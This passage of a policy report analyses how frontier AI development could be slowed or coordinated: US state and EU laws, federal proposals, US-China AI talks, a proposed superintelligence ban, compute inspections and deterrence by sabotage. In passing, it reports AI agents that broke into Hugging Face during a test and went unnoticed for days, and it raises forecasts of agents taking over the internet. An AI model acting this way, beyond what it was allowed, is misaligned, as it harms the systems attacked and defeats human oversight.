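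Miller's argument is convincing for safety findings and common tests, where clear guidelines would probably be enough. It is much weaker for joint delays and caps, because guidelines cannot guarantee that a private plaintiff will lose.

### Why a common legal duty helps

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with one another. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

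A legal duty would also change what companies gain by rushing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company always gets one point more by rushing than by being careful. If a law imposed an expected penalty of 1.5 points on any company that rushes, rushing would leave a company half a point worse off than being careful.

| With the penalty | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
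| A rushes | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Being careful is now better for A whatever B does, so A no longer has to trust B. Any expected penalty above one point has this effect. If regulators catch only 30% of violations, the fine itself must be more than 3.3 points, because a company will discount it by the chance of not being caught.

The same reasoning applies to the cost of safeguards such as monitoring. If the law makes every developer it covers pay that cost, none gains an advantage over the others, but developers in countries without such a law would still have an advantage over all of them.

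### The laws already in force

Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do about dangerous models. Only EU law gives a regulator clear power to take a frontier model off the market for safety reasons.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Can the regulator stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
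| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

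Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also impose fines large enough to matter even to a frontier developer, up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

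The AI Act is weakest before a model reaches the market, because it excludes research, testing and development up to that point. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. But one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, and developers of the most capable models have to manage risks throughout a model's life. No court has decided where the exclusion ends. The answer will determine whether the Commission can do anything about models that a company uses only internally.

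Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, only 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. The act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also leave out important models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. The act counts operations used for reinforcement learning. If the reported figures for those models also include them, its duties for each new frontier model would not apply to those models.

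SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so companies could make a slowdown binding without an agreement between competitors if each wrote the same limit into its framework. But a company could later remove the limit by changing its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Near-identical limits that appeared after a private meeting would also look like an agreement.

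Companies may also divide their promises between documents. OpenAI has a policy for legal compliance, including with the AI Act, that is separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the law enforces only the compliance policy, OpenAI can drop those additional practices at any time.

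New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The version that takes effect in January requires faster incident reports than California's law and creates a state oversight office, but it does not require developers to withhold a model.

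### Federal proposals

The federal government has no comparable law for frontier models, but it has intervened anyway. Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to review a new model before release. The review is voluntary, but a company that declines has to consider what else officials might do. The same administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. These interventions can be quick, but developers can't plan around them because no published rule specifies what triggers or ends them.

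OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to legislate. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory rules that apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Amodei's legislative principles of November would extend government control to training and internal use.

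In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a 269-page bill, the Great American AI Act. It would override some state laws and, ArcaMax reports, extend the 2015 protection for sharing cybersecurity information until 2035. As of December 2026, all these plans were still proposals.

The most disputed part is preemption, where a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI argues that states should converge on common rules that Congress can then adopt nationally. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz calls this a serious starting point but worries that Congress would weaken the state rules, that the administration might not enforce what was left, and that states could no longer make up for this with their own laws. He also thinks fines of a million dollars are far too small.

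The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, adds that Congress could cancel state laws the day a federal act took effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for recursive self-improvement and loss of control and to build a supply of qualified assessors. Unless Congress delayed preemption until that work was done, developers would face weaker rules in the meantime than they do now.

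## Coordination between countries

Even the strictest American law would not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from training a more capable model in China. Similarly, an agreement among American companies could end the race between those that signed it, but they would still be racing against developers abroad.

### How long a lead lasts

American companies could delay frontier AI development by at most the length of their lead over China without falling behind, whether they stopped completely or only slowed down. Dan Wang put that lead at six to nine months in November 2026. If the Americans slowed to half speed, the Chinese companies would need 12 to 18 months to draw level, but the Americans would make six to nine months of ordinary progress in that time, so they would reach any given capability only six to nine months later than otherwise.

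The delay can be longer if Chinese progress partly depends on American progress, for example through distillation or published methods. Let *L* be the lead and *s* the share of Chinese progress that would disappear if American progress stopped. If American companies work at a fraction *u* of their normal speed, Chinese ones work at 1 − *s*(1 − *u*), so the gap closes by (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) months each month. The total delay before China catches up is then

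delay = *L* / (1 − *s*)

An American government would probably want to keep some of the lead in reserve. The next table shows the delay for a lead of six to nine months.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Whole lead used up | Three months kept in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6–9 months | 3–6 months |
| One third | 9–13.5 months | 4.5–9 months |
| One half | 12–18 months | 6–12 months |

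Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American progress, but on these figures, America could gain that time by acting alone only if the share were large, and usually only by giving up most of its lead.

Unreleased models may make the American lead over Chinese companies longer than it looks, but those companies could also close it faster. If they doubled their research speed through automation, a lead of six to nine months would last three to four and a half months.

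In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Including China might therefore make the pause about four times as long, and a halt longer than that would have to cover everyone else.

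### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' September 2026 contacts on AI began in trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within those talks during the eighth round.

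Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their published texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's abbreviation for super intelligence, and China's State Council as calling it one for "AI incidents". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

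The channel would be most useful if one country's AI attacked computers in the other without anyone ordering it to. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had hit a Chinese hospital instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help the hospital stop the agents. But OpenAI didn't notice its own agents for days, and a government can't report an attack that its companies haven't found or haven't told it about.

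Nuclear hotlines show what the channel still needs. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The September announcements include no such commitment and don't define an incident. A hotline also helps only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

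China could accept common safety standards as well as a hotline without changing its official positions on AI, but it would probably resist rules written by an American-led group. During the visit Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The Chinese government had already called for human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In the same document, it opposed both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

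In late October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Xi and Trump's next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The city was hosting the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory meetings, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The consensus may mean little, since the focus he described was safe deployment and responsible use, which hardly anyone opposes.

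In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies, so neither would have to admit foreign inspectors. But duties tied to release would not cover a model that a company only uses internally.

### Britain's compact and OpenAI's standards

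Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails":

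- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The guardrails set no limit on how capable a model may become and no consequences for a country that ignores them. The first guardrail could lead to a capability limit if governments agreed on how to test for control. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer may matter more than the compact's wording, because few governments have staff who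 can test a frontier model.

The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan for a G20 compact needs the support of the United States and China. The plan could also delay rules in Britain, because the government is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). G20 leaders usually hold their summit near the end of the year. Amodei's forecast of agents that might take over the internet was for between March and September 2027, so the compact could easily come too late for that danger.

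On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier AI, including for recursive self-improvement (The News International, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026). In *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, Ruberry (2026) describes this effort as a coalition. On 23 September, the heads of leading AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

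A coalition of allies could agree on tests faster than the UN, where Chatham House thinks the need for consensus weakens agreements until every country will accept them. But how long a delay the coalition could accept would still depend on its lead over China. China might adopt the coalition's tests, as countries often adopt technical standards written elsewhere, but it would have more reason to if its own experts had helped write them.

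### A ban on building superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt, possibly lasting decades, to progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and try to bring in every other country, using access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a penalty.

The proposed agreement would regulate training runs by the number of operations they use. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would ban anything larger. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek used for R1. People could keep using existing models.

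To enforce these limits, members would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants, and officials would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips inside these facilities.

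A small company that stays within the 16-chip limit could break the monitoring rule within weeks but would struggle to train a banned model. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Like any compute threshold, these limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so an unmonitored run could match one of today's banned runs in about four years, or in about two and a half at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through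 interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check medium-sized runs for unapproved methods, because finding them would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

A government could cheat secretly by using undiscovered chips. About 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month, using roughly 1.4 megawatts of electricity, which is not unusual for a large commercial building. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time, and its power supply would be much harder to hide. So a strict limit is harder to police from the outside than a loose one. A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips in its monitored data centres. The other members would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other means of disrupting the project.

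The greatest difficulty is that the agreement controls training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could already do much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more intrusive checks. METR estimates that models were already speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2026. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should stop early and set conservative limits. The ban on research would also cover research done by AI agents. But inspectors would have to distinguish agents that repair a customer's software from agents that improve a training method, which they can't do by counting chips.

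Critics also fear that a government could use this monitoring to oppress people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the present course worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and control shared between countries. Those safeguards would need courts and legislatures that can stop the executive, which China lacks.

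### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Unlike Scher and colleagues' plan, it would not have to stop progress, because it could check any limit that countries agreed on, including a loose one.

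IAEA inspectors start with a country's declaration of how much nuclear material each site holds, and check it against their own measurements, seals and cameras. An AI inspector could do the same with computing time. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, and its operator might declare what those hours were used for.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
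| Serving customers | 3.6 million |
| Approved training | 2.4 million |
| Idle or under repair | 1.0 million |
| Unexplained | 0.2 million |

The unexplained hours are less than 3% of the total. On the assumptions above, they would be enough for about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, and four months of such gaps would add up to more than 10²⁴. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms could be missing without showing up in the accounts. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms may be enough for a bomb, so it also relies on cameras and seals.

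Inspectors would also have to check that declared AI training runs took place as described. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training and check whether it produced the same fingerprint.

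For a coordinated response to work, every country with large data centres would have to join, or the others would have to keep chips away from those that didn't. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy products containing those countries' AI. This would give countries that wanted to trade a reason to regulate their developers properly.

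The obvious way to cheat is to build an undeclared data centre. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. An AI agency would need from the start similar powers to visit undeclared sites.

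Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. Shavit's method partly addresses this, because the training could be repeated in a secure room in the host country, and the inspectors would need to learn only whether the fingerprints matched. But both countries would have to trust the chips that made the recordings. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which suggests Beijing might also be suspicious of an American chip designed to record training for inspectors.

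### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rivals will ever trust inspectors and would rely on deterrence instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining complete dominance through AI, first by spying on the rival's project, then by sabotaging it with cyberattacks, and finally by threatening to bomb its data centres. Because every power knows this, none should try to race ahead. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

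The arrangement needs at least two powers that can each see and damage what the other is building, and each must believe the other would do so. It does not need a signed agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the powers could make it more stable by agreeing on the order in which threats would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. A government that wanted to escape the threat could hide its project, put it underground, spread it over many sites or keep spare copies of the model weights.

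Critics of the idea ask how a government would know when to strike. A decisive advance might come from a new training method that changes nothing visible to satellites, so the attack could easily come too late. A government could also attack by mistake. If two governments each have a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to gain a decisive lead, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The targeted data centres may also serve hospitals and banks, and the other side may not limit its retaliation to cyberattacks.

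Supporters reply that deterrence has never needed a perfectly clear line, and that fear of crossing a vague one can make governments careful. They add that the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone writes a strategy about it, so governments should at least discuss it in advance. This is a good argument for talks about sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme.

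An attack would probably delay an AI project by months, which might be enough to start talks but not to keep the peace for decades. It seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement, and Scher and colleagues' plan includes something similar. An inspection system would at least give a government better evidence before it attacked.

### Export controls as leverage

America could offer China chips in exchange for limits, or withhold them to stay ahead. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the incident hotline and repeats his view that the United States should work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". On this view, the controls support an agreement by preserving the lead that allows America to slow down and by giving China a reason to negotiate. They also make cheating less dangerous, because a country with a seventh of America's computing power would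 take longer to get ahead if it abandoned the deal.

The opposing view is that China won't believe an offer of cooperation from a country that is trying to hold it back. China's 2023 initiative objects to such measures. The controls also push China to build its own chip industry. Tracking chips seems possible today because a few firms outside China, such as TSMC and ASML, dominate the supply. If China could make enough of its own chips, other countries would have to rely on Chinese records to count them.

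Evidence from the Cold War supports both sides. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. When the missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It came back in 1985, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The pressure may have helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in the meantime.

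China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel while export controls were in force and less than three weeks after American agencies accused its companies of distillation. So the controls don't prevent modest agreements. It is less clear whether they would prevent an agreement that included inspections, because inspections would require China to reveal how far behind it was.

America can use chip export controls as leverage only if it is willing to relax them for the right concession. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. He might have secured a safety commitment instead. A future deal could allow sales only to monitored data centres, so that China would gain computing power and inspectors would know where the chips were. But China could later expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

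### How well the nuclear comparison fits

Nuclear weapons leave more physical evidence than AI. Enriching uranium takes large plants, and seismometers can detect an underground test from thousands of kilometres away. In the 1970s the superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so their first arms treaties needed no inspectors on the ground. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen model weights can be copied, and a thief can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

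Even with better evidence, governments often agreed to limit only what they could check. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, largely because the superpowers couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Similarly, an early AI agreement might limit the very large training runs that are easy to find and leave smaller ones for later.

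Coordination on frontier AI would involve fewer countries than coordination on nuclear weapons, at least for now. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while nearly all frontier AI developers are in two. Those two governments could cover almost the whole frontier with one agreement, which was last possible for nuclear weapons in the early 1950s. But other countries can start their own programmes from a downloaded Chinese open model, a shortcut with no nuclear equivalent. The two governments would have to limit open weights too, or their agreement would soon need many more members.

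America's first attempt to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons failed over whether controls or disarmament should come first. In 1946 it proposed an international authority over all dangerous nuclear work and offered to destroy its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted the controls. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Americans had a four-year lead in which to negotiate, compared with six to nine months in frontier AI today.

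The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on civilian use. Uranium for most power stations is enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon usually needs about 90%, so inspectors have a physical quantity to measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used this difference to let countries keep the right to reactors in return for giving up the bomb. AI has no similar gap, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for a thief. An AI treaty could still offer countries access to existing models and monitored chips in return for limits on new models. But more than a billion people already use AI, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year because they expect better models, so countries would have to give up far more than most did when they renounced the bomb.
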